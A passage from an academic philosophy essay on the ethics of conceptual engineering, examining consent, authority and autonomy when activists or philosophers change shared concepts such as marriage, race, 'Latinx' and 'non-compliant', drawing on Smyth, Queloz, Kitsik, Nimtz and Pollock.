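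Queloz and Bieber explain how a government could exploit this. If it controlled which concept of legitimacy people used, it could choose one whose conditions it met. Citizens who applied the concept correctly would then have to conclude that their government was legitimate. Their consent, which was supposed to limit the government's power, would be a product of that power. Queloz and Bieber conclude that engineered consent isn't real consent. It would not be enough for an elected body to choose the concepts, because people would vote in later elections using concepts the government had given them.

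A real example comes from Victor Klemperer, who recorded how the Nazis used language. For twelve years people in Germany increasingly heard the word "heroism" applied only to military bravery. Klemperer later met young people who sincerely wanted to correct what they had learned, but who slipped back into Nazi ways of thinking as soon as the conversation turned to heroism. If someone had asked them during those years whether they approved of how they thought about heroes, the same propaganda would have shaped their answer.

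This problem is worse for some projects than for others. Nobody uses the concept of a planet to decide whether redefining "planet" was a good idea. The danger is greatest with concepts we use to evaluate things, such as freedom, harm and consent itself. Projects that redirect attention are somewhere in between. Philosophers who adopt Schwitzgebel's use of "belief" will think more often about how people act and feel, and these things may come to seem more important simply for that reason.

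It would be too strict, however, to dismiss every approval that a change helps to produce. People usually come to value reading by learning to read, for example. *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch 2020) starts from the view that consent is extremely important but often suspicious. We can be suspicious of consent without ignoring it. Queloz and Bieber add that if we rejected every concept that had spread partly through someone's power, we would have none left to think with.

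An engineer might try to avoid the circularity by asking what people would say if they judged the change by their old concepts. The new concept couldn't then influence the verdict, but the old one could bias people against its replacement. For example, a man who thinks of duelling as a matter of honour may regard any attempt to call it murder as cowardly. If people judged the change by the new concept instead, the engineer would in effect set the standard for judging their own proposal.

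Requiring approval by both would prevent some abuses. Citizens who remember that a legitimate government has to win elections could reject a definition on which it only has to keep order. The term "sexual harassment" would probably pass. Before it existed, a woman whose boss had driven her out of her job could see that this was frightening and unfair, and that a name would help her explain it. Women who now have the term can also see why it is useful. But the duellist, judging by his old concept, would reject a change that we have good reason to welcome, so a project can be justified without both kinds of approval. Passing both tests also proves less if the same propagandists shaped both concepts.

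It may be better to judge a change by concepts that the engineer has left alone. The duellist can count how many of his friends have died, whatever he calls it. Biologists can check whether they make better predictions without "innate". This is harder if a project changes many related words at once, because people then have fewer independent standards to judge it by.

Approval that passes such a test is good evidence that a change has helped people or fits what they care about, but it doesn't retroactively give the engineer permission to make the change. Permission has to come from the targets themselves, and if the engineer asks them beforehand, they can answer using concepts the engineer hasn't yet changed.

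## Reasonable endorsement and the authority to change a shared concept

The speakers of a language share its words. No single speaker can forbid a change in what a word means, but an outsider can't simply impose one. Whoever makes the change needs the standing to manage the shared words on everyone's behalf. Smyth, in *The New Philosopher-Kings*, calls this standing "social authority" and argues that conceptual engineers need it but seldom ask whether they have it.

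If an engineer did have the authority to change a shared concept, they wouldn't need permission from every speaker, so authority might justify a project where consent can't. Smyth applies the argument only to engineering with practical aims, and sets aside projects that aim to describe nature correctly, such as scientists' decision that whales are mammals and not fish.

### Why Smyth thinks concepts aren't tools

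Smyth argues against consequentialism about concepts, the view that a concept is better the more value it produces, counted impartially, and that engineers should aim for better concepts. Nobody in the field has explicitly endorsed this view, but Smyth finds it behind talk of cost-benefit analyses, "impact" and what concepts are for. If a concept matters only because it performs a function, then it matters only because of its effects, even if the function is a noble one. On this view, engineers should revise a concept whose function is to secure people's rights if a hundred people would gain rights and one person would lose them.

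Smyth compares concepts with hearts. An artificial heart might pump better than yours and last longer. If you still wanted to keep your own heart because it is yours, you wouldn't necessarily be making a mistake, so a heart's value must depend on more than how well it pumps. Smyth thinks people can have this kind of reason to keep a concept.

Some philosophers think concepts are abstract objects, which people can grasp or fail to grasp but can't alter. Others think they are mental representations or abilities, which engineers can alter only by altering somebody's mind. So whatever an engineer can change is part of a person, and many people doubt that persons belong in a cost-benefit analysis.

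The fact that a concept is part of someone's mind doesn't show that changing it wrongs them. My belief that the shop closes at six is also part of my mind, and nobody wrongs me by correcting it. Smyth accepts that trying to improve people isn't wrong in itself, and relies more on a narrower class of concepts, which help to constitute people's identities. "House" refers to something outside the person who uses it, whereas people use "Japanese" and "lesbian" to say who they are. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah describes how people use the labels available to them to shape their plans and their ideas of a good life. Smyth thinks an engineer who asks which of our values such a concept promotes has overlooked that the concept may itself be one of our values.

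### The right to a concept and the authority to change it

Smyth uses the history of the word "gay" to show when a right to a concept begins. The word once meant cheerful or showy. By 1960 it had become a slur for homosexual men, and because other people had imposed it on them, they didn't yet have a right to keep it. Gay people then reclaimed the word, took pride in it and came to understand their lives in terms of it. Anyone who now got us all to return to the original meaning would almost certainly wrong them.

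The right is a claim against the community of speakers, or against an engineer powerful enough to change how the community talks. It isn't a claim against each individual, so nobody wrongs gay people by singing an old carol about "gay apparel". Queloz (2024), in *Virtues, Rights, or Consequences*, asks whether it makes sense to speak of rights to use certain concepts at all. On Smyth's fairly definite account, people have a right to live among others who generally respect the boundaries within which they formed their identities. This right is demanding because it gives each group a claim over how everyone else classifies people, and those others also have sovereignty over their own thinking.

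According to Smyth, people are entitled to have their existing concepts changed only by someone with the authority to do so. On this view, the entitlement is stronger the more a concept defines who they are, but they may forfeit it by taking part in injustice.

An engineer has authority only if they can truthfully connect their aims and methods with strong practical reasons that members of the population have. This means that someone could show most reflective, well-informed members that they have strong reasons to endorse the change. Nobody has to actually agree, and a few people with no reason to endorse the change can't block it. The strong reasons also don't have to outweigh the reasons against the change. A woman might have a strong reason to welcome a wider definition of "disability", because it would help her brother, and an even stronger reason to oppose it, because it would reduce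 the support her daughter gets. She would still count towards the engineer's majority. So a change could in principle meet the condition even if most people would be right, on balance, to oppose it.

Smyth offers this only as a necessary condition, which is enough for the argument against consequentialism. A change could produce more value than any alternative even if most of the people affected had no strong reason to endorse it. As an atheist, Smyth is inclined to believe that humanity would be better off if the concept of God included the idea of a myth, but denies that this would give anyone the authority to change the concept.

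A subtler consequentialist might say that we'll get the best concepts if people believe in rights to concepts and never think about total value. Smyth replies that somebody would still have to choose this strategy for the sake of total value and hide that reason from everybody else, so they couldn't explain their authority to the public. This seems right, but consequences can still matter a great deal within Smyth's theory. Most people have strong reasons to want fewer accidents and less misery, so an engineer who can bring these about can give them a truthful reason for the change.

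### Widening "marriage"

Many married people complained that including same-sex couples would devalue the concept of marriage. Smyth takes the complaint seriously because people identify strongly with family roles that depend on traditional ideas about marriage. But Smyth argues that people can't legitimately dissent if their opposition comes from an obvious bias or factual mistakes. In the mid-1990s, nearly half of the Americans who opposed same-sex marriage reported disgust towards gay and lesbian people, and about the same proportion falsely believed that homosexuality is a choice. Opposition has declined as both have become less common. Smyth is confident that, without these distortions, most people, and possibly all, would have strong reasons to approve of the change, but admits that the full argument remains to be made.

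The figures don't show exactly how many opponents this covers. Depending on how much the disgusted half and the mistaken half overlapped, between almost none and about half of all opponents had neither the disgust nor the mistaken belief. A woman who regards marriage as a sacrament might have been among those who had neither. Even people who felt disgust may have had other reasons for their view.

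But Smyth only needs most people to have strong reasons to support the change. Imagine a community of 1,000 in which 400 have such reasons and 600 oppose the change, 300 of them because of disgust and false beliefs. If someone could show those 300 that they too had strong reasons to support it, the total would be 700, even if the other 300 had none.

But removing a bad reason for opposing something doesn't give anyone a good reason to support it. Smyth imagines an activist telling an opponent that a more rational version of them would have "no significant problem" with the change, which is much weaker than having strong reasons to endorse it. To meet Smyth's condition, the activist would also have to offer reasons that draw on what opponents themselves value. Some opponents, for example, have gay children whom they want to see settled. Others think marriage makes couples more faithful and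 responsible, which is a reason to want more couples to marry.

### Redefining race

In 2000 the philosopher Sally Haslanger proposed new definitions of race and gender. She defined a racial group as people whom society treats as subordinate or privileged because of bodily features that others take as signs of ancestry in some part of the world. She wanted the concept to help people understand racial oppression, achieve equality and eventually reach a society in which nobody belongs to a race. If people adopted her definition, being Black would mean being subordinated in a certain way, and ending that subordination would also end Blackness.

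The philosopher Chike Jeffers objects that being Black means more than any list of problems can cover. Jeffers also finds joy in it, through art, ritual and ways of speaking, and pride in what Black people have contributed to Western culture. Kathryn Belle writes that race has come to stand for belonging, the memory of struggle and the motivation to achieve new things. Smyth reports that many Black people from different walks of life say much the same.

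An engineer could set this resistance aside, as Smyth sets aside opposition to same-sex marriage, only by showing that it rests on bias or error. Opposition to same-sex marriage can rest on disgust, which is a recognisable source of bias, or on the mistaken belief that people choose their sexual orientation. Taking joy in a shared culture is neither a bias nor an error, so Smyth concludes that the redefinition almost certainly couldn't acquire the authority it needs.

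Smyth is right about the difference between the cases, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the condition as stated, which allows people to have strong reasons on both sides. Jeffers and Belle give strong reasons against the redefinition, but Black people who love their culture may also have strong reasons to want a vocabulary that makes oppression easier to see. To get the result Smyth wants, the condition would have to be stricter. It might say, for example, that a change mustn't destroy something the people concerned reasonably regard as central to their lives.

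Haslanger has since said that she meant the proposal mainly to start a discussion, and has described racial identities as potentially positive and empowering even for people in an oppressed position. Smyth thinks this still values identity only as a protection against injustice. But if Haslanger only wants discussion, readers can reject the proposal and nobody needs authority over them. Activists who want to go further could keep the current meaning of "Black" and introduce a separate term for people whom society treats as Haslanger describes. Smyth's theory makes this much easier to justify than changing what "Black" means.

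### New words and "Latinx"

Smyth thinks engineers who only add concepts don't have to explain their authority to anyone, because they aren't changing a concept that already plays a part in somebody's life. One example is the philosopher Kate Manne, who uses the new word "himpathy" for the excessive sympathy that people show to powerful men.

That is a good reason to exempt her from the rule about changing people's existing concepts, but it doesn't answer the complaint about sovereignty. A new word can change what people notice and infer as much as a redefined one can, as "homophobic" did. Suppose some newspaper editors agreed to put "himpathy" into every report of a trial, so that readers would come to distrust any sympathy they felt for a male defendant. The readers could reasonably object, even though they would have lost no concept.

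It is also hard to tell which projects only add a concept. Smyth gives the introduction of "sexual harassment" as an example of a purely additive project. Gibbons, in *Conceptual Engineering and the Dynamics of Linguistic Intervention*, treats the same example as an improvement to the existing concept of harassment, which wasn't fine-grained enough. Many managers who had thought of their behaviour as flirting must have felt that people were changing the concept of flirting too. Smyth notes in passing that if the meanings of words depend on each other, nobody can add a concept without revising some others.

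Inventors of a new word can't control how it spreads either. Gibbons discusses "disinformation", which means information that someone has deliberately made false or misleading. The word is useful because deliberate falsehoods call for different remedies from honest mistakes, but it also gives politicians another way to discredit their opponents.

The exemption is weakest when a new word names people. It is easy to ignore "lottocracy", a word for political systems that choose officials by lottery, but harder to ignore a new name for yourself. "Latinx" is a gender-neutral alternative to "Latino" and "Latina", and its supporters value it partly because it includes people who are neither men nor women. A student who calls themself Latinx changes nobody else's concept, but a university that begins to call all its students of Latin American descent Latinx is renaming people who already had a name.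 If the new word catches on there, using "Latino" may start to suggest that the speaker doesn't care about inclusion. In practice the university is then revising an identity-constituting concept, so Smyth's condition should apply.

Few of the people "Latinx" is supposed to cover use it for themselves. This doesn't settle whether the university has authority, because Smyth's condition is about the reasons people could be shown to have. Some may never have heard the word, so we can't infer from their not using it whether they would reject it. Of those who do reject it, some complain that it is awkward to say in Spanish or that outsiders thought of it, and others don't want to acknowledge that anyone is neither a man nor a woman. Smyth could hardly dismiss complaints about pronunciation as bias, but might dismiss at least some opposition of this last kind. A survey would therefore have to ask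 people why they reject the word, preferably after they had heard the case for it. If the word made voters turn against politicians who support the people it is meant to include, even those people might have a strong reason not to promote it.

### Reasons to use a concept and permission to spread it

Other philosophers use "authority" for a property of concepts. Queloz (2022), in *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem*, asks why we should let a new or revised concept guide our thought and conduct. For example, people who use the concept of blasphemy see a reason not to make certain jokes. Someone who questions the concept's authority asks why anyone should think in terms of blasphemy at all, rather than whether a particular joke is blasphemous. Queloz (2025), in *The Ethics of Conceptualization*, calls the answers to such questions "reasons for reasons", because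 they are reasons to use a concept that leads people to see other reasons.

To find such reasons, we have to understand a concept without yet living by it, as an outsider can understand the Sabbath without observing it. We then ask what the concept would do for us. Greater precision usually isn't reason enough to adopt it. Queloz borrows Wittgenstein's remark that someone who wants a bread knife won't be grateful for a razor blade just because it is sharper. If a philosopher sharpened the vague concept of a person and the new version permitted killing some infants, most people would rather keep the vague one.

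Consistency isn't always enough to give a concept authority either. Ronald Dworkin proposed defining liberty and equality so that the two could never conflict. Bernard Williams replied that people value liberty because they don't want to be in someone else's power, and that no definition will remove that concern. Queloz argues that if satisfying it sometimes means giving up some equality, concepts that hide the conflict serve us worse than concepts that reveal it. Queloz concludes that a concept has authority for us when using it helps with concerns we had before the engineer intervened. This condition also helps with the problem of circular approval, because the engineer can't appeal to a concern that the new concept has created.

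Köhler and Veluwenkamp (2024), in *Conceptual Engineering: For What Matters*, think that Queloz's account makes too much depend on what people happen to care about. They imagine a community with decisive reasons to include same-sex couples in its concept of marriage. The change would only frustrate the concerns of one group in the community, however long that group reflected. Queloz's account gives this group no reason to adopt the wider concept. Köhler and Veluwenkamp argue that people can have outlooks so corrupt that they can't see the reasons they have. In their view, an engineer should design a concept to have whatever effects give people good reasons to use it, whether or not everyone can recognise those reasons.

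Even if conceptual engineers are right about which concept to design, it doesn't follow that anybody may impose it. You may have excellent reasons to learn the piano, but that doesn't entitle your neighbour to sign you up for lessons. Smyth makes the same point about Queloz, who asks which concepts we have reason to use, not who may change them.

Köhler and Veluwenkamp recognise that putting a concept into practice raises political questions of its own. A government has to justify its procedure for setting taxes, but it doesn't have to justify each tax to every taxpayer in terms that the taxpayer accepts. Köhler and Veluwenkamp suggest that engineers might similarly look for fair procedures for adopting concepts, but leave the details to others. They add that it is better to give people reasons they can accept as well. They also mention Smyth's concern about identity as one consideration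 that can count against a design however well it performs its function, just as being toxic would count against a knife that cuts well.

Most conceptual engineers can't appeal to a procedure, because they haven't followed one. A legislature can vote to change the law of marriage, but nobody votes on what people should think of when they hear the word "marriage". Queloz and Bieber point out that societies could give someone more control over conceptual change, but oppose doing so in general.

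An activist or a philosopher therefore usually has to rely on people's reasons to endorse the change, and these reasons alone can't give the engineer full authority. If you design an excellent parking scheme for your street, and most of your neighbours have strong reasons to endorse it, you still don't have the authority to fine them.

### How far to correct people's reasons

Smyth calls the authority condition a hypothetical consent model. If Enoch is right that hypothetical consent can't stand in for a sovereign person's actual consent, meeting the condition doesn't show that anyone has given permission. Meeting it can still show that someone who manages a shared concept is serving the people who share it. How well it shows this depends on how much we correct those people's views before consulting their reasons.

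Prejudice could block any reform if we corrected none of people's views, but every reform would pass if we corrected all the views the engineer disagreed with. Smyth admits that it is difficult to decide how far to go, and proposes correcting only for obvious bias and factual error. To apply this rule, an engineer needs evidence of bias beyond the fact that people oppose the project. The American figures on disgust are evidence of this kind, because researchers could measure disgust without assuming that the respondents were wrong about marriage. Someone who accused Jeffers of bias merely for resisting Haslanger's definition would have no such evidence.

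An engineer who uses the facts to discount opponents should also use them to discount supporters, although Smyth discusses only opponents. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people have what look like strong reasons to endorse a new definition of "bullying", but 200 of them have no reason except a false report that the definition has halved assaults in schools. Once we correct that mistake, only 400 supporters with apparently strong reasons are left.

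A harder question is what makes something a person's reason. Smyth connects authority with the "well-informed values" of the people affected, which suggests that a reason has to appeal to something they already care about. In that case, people with cruel values and a perfect grasp of the facts may have no strong reason to endorse a just reform. If we say instead that they have reasons to be just whether or not they care about justice, the reform meets Smyth's condition. But then engineers who are sure their reform is just will conclude that everyone has strong reasons to endorse it, and the condition would no longer protect people from being managed by someone who is certain of knowing better.

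### Whose reasons count

A majority could therefore block justice for a minority. Imagine a country where nine people in ten use a concept of citizenship that excludes the tenth. The majority gets cheap labour and extra political power from this. They feel no disgust and know all the relevant facts, but they want to keep their advantages. An engineer who wants to widen the concept probably can't show most of this population that they have strong reasons to endorse the change.

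Smyth could say that the nine have forfeited their right by taking part in injustice. That seems correct, but it relies on a judgment about justice that we must reach independently of the authority condition. Smyth also says that nobody should modify an identity-constituting concept if nobody has the authority to. This is too strict as a general rule, because the citizenship case shows that preventing a serious injustice can matter more than having authority. The excluded people might still do better to demand the vote directly, since they can gain it by law before anyone's concept changes.

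The result also depends on which population we ask about. In discussing "gay", Smyth considers whether gay people have reasons to endorse a change, and in discussing "Black", whether African Americans do. But most English speakers use both words. Haslanger once suggested a test that gives special weight to whether subordinated people and their allies would find a revised concept useful in their pursuit of justice. Smyth objects that this test doesn't explain the engineer's authority over everyone else, but Smyth's own treatment of race doesn't explain it either.

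Suppose that a community has 1,000 speakers, 130 of them Black. An engineer wants to redefine "Black", and 800 of the other speakers have strong reasons to endorse the redefinition, but only 30 of the Black speakers do. So 83% of the community has strong reasons to endorse it, but only 23% of the people whose identity is at stake do. It would be strange to say that the engineer had the authority to make this change, particularly as Smyth thinks the right is stronger for people whom a concept helps to define.

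One solution is to require a majority in both groups. This works fairly well for "Black", because one group obviously has far more at stake. It works less well for "marriage", since both same-sex couples and traditionally minded couples may see the concept as part of who they are. If most members of one group had strong reasons to endorse a change and most members of the other didn't, the engineer would have to decide which group's claim was stronger, and Smyth's theory doesn't explain how.

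### Reasons to resist and reasons the engineer creates

In an earlier paper, *Rational Conceptual Conflict and the Implementation Problem*, Gibbons divides people's incentives to obstruct engineers into material, social and moral ones. A delivery company that would owe its drivers sick pay if they counted as employees has a material incentive to resist a wider concept of an employee. A churchgoer who would lose friends by talking about marriage in the new way has a social one. Neither has to be biased or misinformed, so correcting for bias and error leaves their reasons as strong as before, and an engineer can't assume that people who resist haven't understood.

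Gibbons recommends that engineers focus more on the rewards and penalties attached to conceptual conflict, and create settings in which people benefit from cooperating. This can be harmless, as when a charity translates its leaflets to make a new term easier to learn. But changing people's incentives can also create the kind of reasons that are relevant to Smyth's condition. An employee who will lose her job unless she adopts a new vocabulary has a strong practical reason to adopt it. If that reason counted, engineers would have authority over anyone they could threaten or bribe.

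We should therefore leave out reasons that exist only because the engineer has attached a reward or penalty to the change. Queloz's restriction to concerns that people had beforehand isn't quite enough, because the employee already wanted to keep her job and the engineer only connected her job to the word.

### Endorsing a change but not how it was made

Suppose the doctors in a hospital call patients "non-compliant" when they don't take their medicine. The managers think this word makes patients sound disobedient. They would prefer "non-adherent", hoping doctors will then ask about costs and side effects before blaming anybody. Of the hospital's 200 doctors, 160 have strong reasons to endorse the change, because they want their patients to get better and the old word makes that harder. But the managers tell no one. They set the records system to replace "non-compliant" with "non-adherent"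 whenever a doctor types it, and wait for the doctors to start using the new word themselves.

Some of the 160 doctors could reasonably object when they found out that the managers had tried to change how they thought about their patients and had put a word in their notes that they hadn't written. These doctors can consistently say that "non-adherent" is the better word and that the managers had no right to insert it secretly. The other 40 might also object to the word itself, which some of them may think is a euphemism that hides the fact that patients sometimes refuse treatment.

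Smyth's first statement of the condition can accommodate the doctors' objection, because it requires engineers to relate their chosen means, as well as their ends, to people's reasons. In the discussions of marriage and race, however, Smyth asks only whether people have reasons to endorse the new concept. An engineer should ask about both the concept and the means, because the managers would meet the condition for the word but might well fail it for the software.

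Passing both tests wouldn't remove every complaint. Even if most of the doctors get so many emails that they have strong reasons to prefer a silent change, the others could reasonably feel that the managers had violated their sovereignty. A majority can settle which word the hospital uses on its forms, because the forms belong to everyone who works there, but it can't waive each doctor's right over their own thinking.

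The managers' strong case for the new word doesn't excuse their silence either. If someone could show most of the doctors good reasons to endorse it, the managers could have done so, since they presumably know those reasons. The doctors who were convinced could then have started writing "non-adherent" themselves.

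## Choosing means that leave people more control

The hospital managers who secretly changed "non-compliant" to "non-adherent" had a good case for the new word, and most of the complaint against them was about how they introduced it. The less a project controls people's thinking, the weaker their complaint against it is, and the less justification the engineer needs. So an engineer should look for a way to make the same change that leaves people more control before arguing that the benefits outweigh the complaint.

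Kitsik discusses an example from the philosopher Rachel Fraser. Football fans sometimes say that one team is "raping" another. Fraser argues that this metaphor makes it easier to think of rape victims as humiliated, or as people who should have fought harder, and harder to think of them as victims of a serious injustice. Suppose a charity wants fans to drop the metaphor. It could use any of these means, which take roughly increasing amounts of control:

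| Means | What the charity does | Reach | What remains of the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained offer | Publishes an article on how the metaphor affects people's thinking and asks readers to drop it | Readers who agree | Nothing, because readers can refuse |
| Public debate | Invites fans to discuss the metaphor and revises its proposal if they have better arguments | More people, but slowly, and the charity may lose | Little for those who take part, more for those who never hear of it |
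| Disclosed norm campaign | Persuades popular commentators to stop, and announces that it hopes fans will follow them | Many fans who never consider the argument | Some, though fans can find out what is going on and refuse |
| Undisclosed influence | Persuades the same commentators but asks them not to mention it | The same fans, perhaps with less resistance | All of it |
| Institutional enforcement | Gets a broadcaster to ban the metaphor on air | All the broadcaster's commentators, and their audience | Commentators lose a choice at work, and the fans' complaint depends on whether they know about the ban |

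The last two could arguably change places. A ban controls what commentators say more tightly than a quiet request does, but commentators know about the ban, can argue against it, and can still think as they like. Fans who don't know about the quiet request can't question its effect on them. Secrecy therefore tends to leave people less control over what they think, and enforcement less control over what they say. The biology editors who secretly delete "innate" from every paper combine secrecy with enforcement.

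The gentlest means usually reach the fewest people. Kitsik points out that convincing a few friends to drop the metaphor isn't enough, because the problem extends across a whole culture. An engineer can make up some of the difference with more effort, for example by asking clubs to print the article in their match programmes. Refusals also reduce a method's reach, but it would be odd to count them as a defect when the method is meant to let people refuse.

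### Norm campaigns that persuade or threaten

Kitsik cites Nimtz's proposal to change social norms as an example of paternalistic conceptual engineering. In 2024 Nimtz replied that it relies on persuasion throughout. The engineer is supposed to do four things:

1. Find a group that accepts the new rule for using a word, or nearly does, and that most speakers look to or could come to look to.
2. Convince the group's members that people ought to follow the rule.
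3. Convince most other speakers to look to this group, and tell them that its members follow the rule and think others should.
4. Convince those speakers that the group has good reasons for its view.

Speakers then have what Nimtz calls oblique motivation. They follow a rule they may not have examined themselves, because they believe people they trust have legitimate reasons for it. Since Kitsik contrasts paternalism with rational persuasion, Nimtz concludes that this procedure isn't paternalistic.

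Nimtz is right that the procedure leaves people more control than Kitsik's criticism suggests. A fan who hears that commentators have dropped a metaphor for good reasons can ask what the reasons are. But for Kitsik, consulting people includes explaining how a change is meant to affect their thinking. Nimtz's speakers learn whom to follow and that the group's reasons are good, but they needn't learn that the new usage is meant to change what they infer. An engineer could tell them this at the fourth step, which would answer most of the remaining objection. Some of it might persist because, as Nimtz concedes, people may in practice also comply out of bias or worry about the consequences of not conforming.

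The procedure also needs a group that most speakers are willing to follow. Nimtz thinks there is no such group for a word like "liberal", which political camps interpret differently. So the procedure is least available for the most contested words.

Nimtz also describes a "dark" version of the procedure. A group of like-minded people declares itself the authority on a word and agrees that breaking its rule for using the word is intolerable. It then makes this known and threatens to publicly shame anyone who breaks the rule or doesn't recognise the group's authority. Nimtz thinks this may often work better than persuasion and could occasionally promote a good concept. But the method doesn't require a good case for the new rule, so it invites abuse, and Nimtz accepts that its targets can reasonably object on grounds of sovereignty.

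Both versions rely on social norms and start with a small group, so the risk depends on the procedure as well as the use of norms. We can tell them apart by what happens to someone who hears the case and openly declines. A campaign may also change from one version to the other. The charity might only want commentators to set an example, but its supporters could start hounding fans who don't follow that example. An engineer who starts a norm campaign should therefore be ready to defend people who refuse.

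### Taking part in shaping a shared language

Even in an open campaign, some people design a concept for others to use. In 2023 Kitsik proposed an alternative called participatory conceptual engineering. People openly and more or less rationally discuss how to shape a shared language, mainly aiming to govern their own concepts and thereby their own beliefs.

Georgi Gardiner's work on the concept of love suggests how this might work. If someone develops feelings for an authority figure, thinking of those feelings as "true love" suggests an opportunity to pursue even at great sacrifice, "limerence" an unhealthy state to overcome, and "puppy love" something that will soon pass. Friends who discuss when each term is apt help shape words that will later guide how they understand their own feelings.

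People could each decide privately how to use a word, but they have only limited control over their own concepts while everyone around them talks in the old way. Deciding alone, they would also miss out on what other people know. Kitsik therefore thinks people can indirectly control their automatic associations by helping to change the language that produces them.

The proposal rests on epistemic autonomy, which Kitsik understands as governing one's own beliefs. People can do this while relying on experts, provided they choose carefully whom to trust. Kitsik distinguishes autonomy as a right, as an ideal and as a duty:

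- The right is a right not to have other people govern our beliefs. It doesn't entitle anyone to surroundings that have no influence on them, which would be impossible. But people may object if others design their surroundings too thoroughly in order to shape their thinking, even if the designers are competent and kind.
- The ideal is to have the motivation and ability to govern our beliefs well, which Kitsik regards as part of a good life. Daniella Meehan imagines a man called Harry, whose flatmate offers him a discount on a reliable newspaper and leaves neutral news programmes on. Meehan compares this to putting bubble wrap around a vase. Harry may end up better informed, but his own habits of thought are as fragile as before.
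- The duty is one we owe to our community, as Clifford thought. A society needs most people to take responsibility for their beliefs, so we can also criticise the flatmate for doing work that Harry ought to do himself.

Participatory conceptual engineering is meant to respect all of these. Nobody imposes a concept, and the participants practise governing their own thinking and do their share of the work. Participating doesn't require writing articles. In one of Kitsik's examples, a man's friends at the pub insist that only a direct boss can sexually harass an employee. He can take part by asking why they use the term that way and discussing their reasons.

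Only a breach of the right gives people a complaint about their sovereignty. Harry's flatmate may leave him no better at choosing a newspaper, but that alone doesn't wrong him. The ideal and the duty matter when an engineer chooses between means that all respect the right. A philosopher who publishes a good definition leaves readers free to reject it, but readers who simply accept it may be no better at judging the next one. This is a reason to prefer a debate, even though neither method violates anyone's sovereignty.

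Kitsik's description of the participants' aims fits some projects better than others. Friends talking about love may well be trying to understand their own feelings. But most of the charity's supporters probably don't use the football metaphor themselves and want to change how other people think. Their discussion can still be respectful, because they argue openly and accept refusals, but it isn't mainly self-government.

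Podosky goes further in *Conceptual economics Contra conceptual engineering* (2026), denying that anyone can redesign a concept from outside the practices that sustain it. On this view, concepts exist because people keep creating, reproducing, contesting and policing them. Podosky compares this activity to labour in an economy. Philosophers who try to improve a concept take part in the same labour, rather than designing a product that they must then find a way to implement.

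If Podosky is right, the people who engineer concepts from above are also participants, but that doesn't make them equal to the others. The biology editors belong to the practice of biology just as their authors do, but only the editors can delete a word from everyone's papers. The authors object to that difference in power, and their objection doesn't depend on the editors being outsiders.

### Little influence, unequal knowledge and people who stay out

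One person's arguments rarely change a language, so taking part may seem a poor way to govern one's beliefs. Kitsik replies that people can exercise control even when they depend on helpful circumstances and other people's cooperation. The duty to take part therefore requires only reasonable effort.

This seems right about the duty, but it overstates how much control participants have. If I argue against a new usage and lose, my associations may change just as much as if I had taken no part. Feinberg's sovereign decides alone, so a small share in a joint decision isn't sovereignty. I have less to complain about than someone who was steered in secret, because the others gave me their reasons and listened to mine, but I still didn't control the result.

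Another objection is that some people know much more than others, and the rest should defer to them. Kitsik agrees that the public needn't help develop the concepts of quantum physics. But knowledge relevant to everyday concepts is often more widespread than it seems. Disabled people and researchers may know most about disability, but other people are more likely to know what it is like to worry about using the wrong word. Kitsik adds that even when wider participation makes a discussion worse, the value of autonomy might outweigh the loss. People who ask questions and make their own arguments are also better placed to understand why a concept is good than people who only choose an expert to follow.

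How convincing this is depends on whom a worse concept would harm. Friends who settle on a slightly confused idea of love mostly harm themselves, whereas disabled people would suffer from other people's confusion about disability. Participants can't accept that risk on someone else's behalf, just as jurors can't accept the risk of a wrongful conviction on a defendant's behalf. Kitsik allows experts to lead in some areas, such as shaping beliefs about climate change. The participatory approach is meant more for stereotypes and expectations about how people should live, but Kitsik leaves open exactly why autonomy matters more there.

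Many people won't take part at all. Kitsik acknowledges that people are often not very interested in taking care of their beliefs, and that nobody can join every discussion, so people should prioritize those that affect them or that they know something about. To get more people involved, Kitsik recommends teaching children to learn from those who disagree with them and making public debate more egalitarian, but admits this is only rough advice.

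People who stay out of the discussion may still be targets, depending on what the participants are trying to do. Suppose 60 of a company's 200 employees attend meetings to discuss what they should count as bullying. If the 60 want to clarify their own thinking, the other 140 aren't targets, even if some of them later pick up the new usage. But if the organisers are counting on the 140 to absorb it, they are targets nobody has consulted, however good the discussion was. One test is whether the organisers would consider the meetings worthwhile if the other 140 kept their old concept.

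Some of the 140 may also have stronger complaints than others. Someone who knew about the meetings but preferred to do other work could have spoken up, although staying away doesn't mean they agreed with the result. A night-shift cleaner who could never attend had no more say than if there had been no meetings. The organisers could partly answer the cleaner's complaint by holding meetings at different times, circulating a draft, and staying open to later objections.

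### Adopting a concept for the right reasons

Pollock (2019), in *Conceptual Engineering and Semantic Deference*, argues that a project that aims to undo oppression succeeds with a person only if they adopt the new concept because they understand why it is morally better. For such projects, then, reaching more people may not be worth a stronger complaint.

Pollock's main example is the inclusion of same-sex couples in the concept of marriage. Cheshire Calhoun argues that American culture treated marriage and the family as the foundation of civil society, so regarding gay men and lesbians as unfit for marriage meant regarding them as lesser citizens. If a project aims to end that attitude, paying someone to use the wider concept of marriage won't achieve much. She may apply the word to same-sex couples every time and still think they are inferior.

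People who adopt a concept because experts use it present a similar problem. It makes sense to accept a doctor's correction about what "arthritis" means. But a person who includes same-sex couples only because the dictionary does would exclude them again if the dictionary changed. Pollock thinks the project has succeeded only when the person would resist such a correction for moral reasons. Pollock accepts that trusting people who have experienced the oppression may be an important stage, but thinks the person must eventually understand the reasons herself.

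By this standard, people who follow a norm out of oblique motivation fall short, and people who don't know that anyone has influenced them probably do too. This changes the comparison between persuasion and pressure. In the earlier invented example, open persuasion changed the concepts of 250 people, and norm pressure changed those of 600. Suppose that all 250 understood the moral reasons, but only 200 of the 600 did. Persuasion would then do more for the project's aim, despite changing fewer people's concepts.

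Pollock accepts that adopting a concept for other reasons can have significant benefits. A gay couple can marry whatever the registrar thinks of them. A rape survivor watching football doesn't have to hear the metaphor, even if the commentator avoids it only to keep a job. So the argument is strongest against pressure meant to change attitudes, and much weaker against pressure meant to stop people from saying or doing something hurtful. Some people might also comply first and understand the reasons later. An engineer who relies on this would need evidence that it happens, since people can also comply for years and learn only to keep quiet.

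### Power that outlasts a project

A harmless project may use means that would be dangerous if other people used them. This concern is the basis of Queloz and Bieber's liberal argument for keeping conceptual engineering difficult. They draw on the political theorist Judith Shklar's "liberalism of fear", which begins with the memory of how powerful people have abused weaker ones and doesn't require a theory of natural rights. On this view, we should give an institution only as much power as we would be willing for it to have if the wrong people controlled it.

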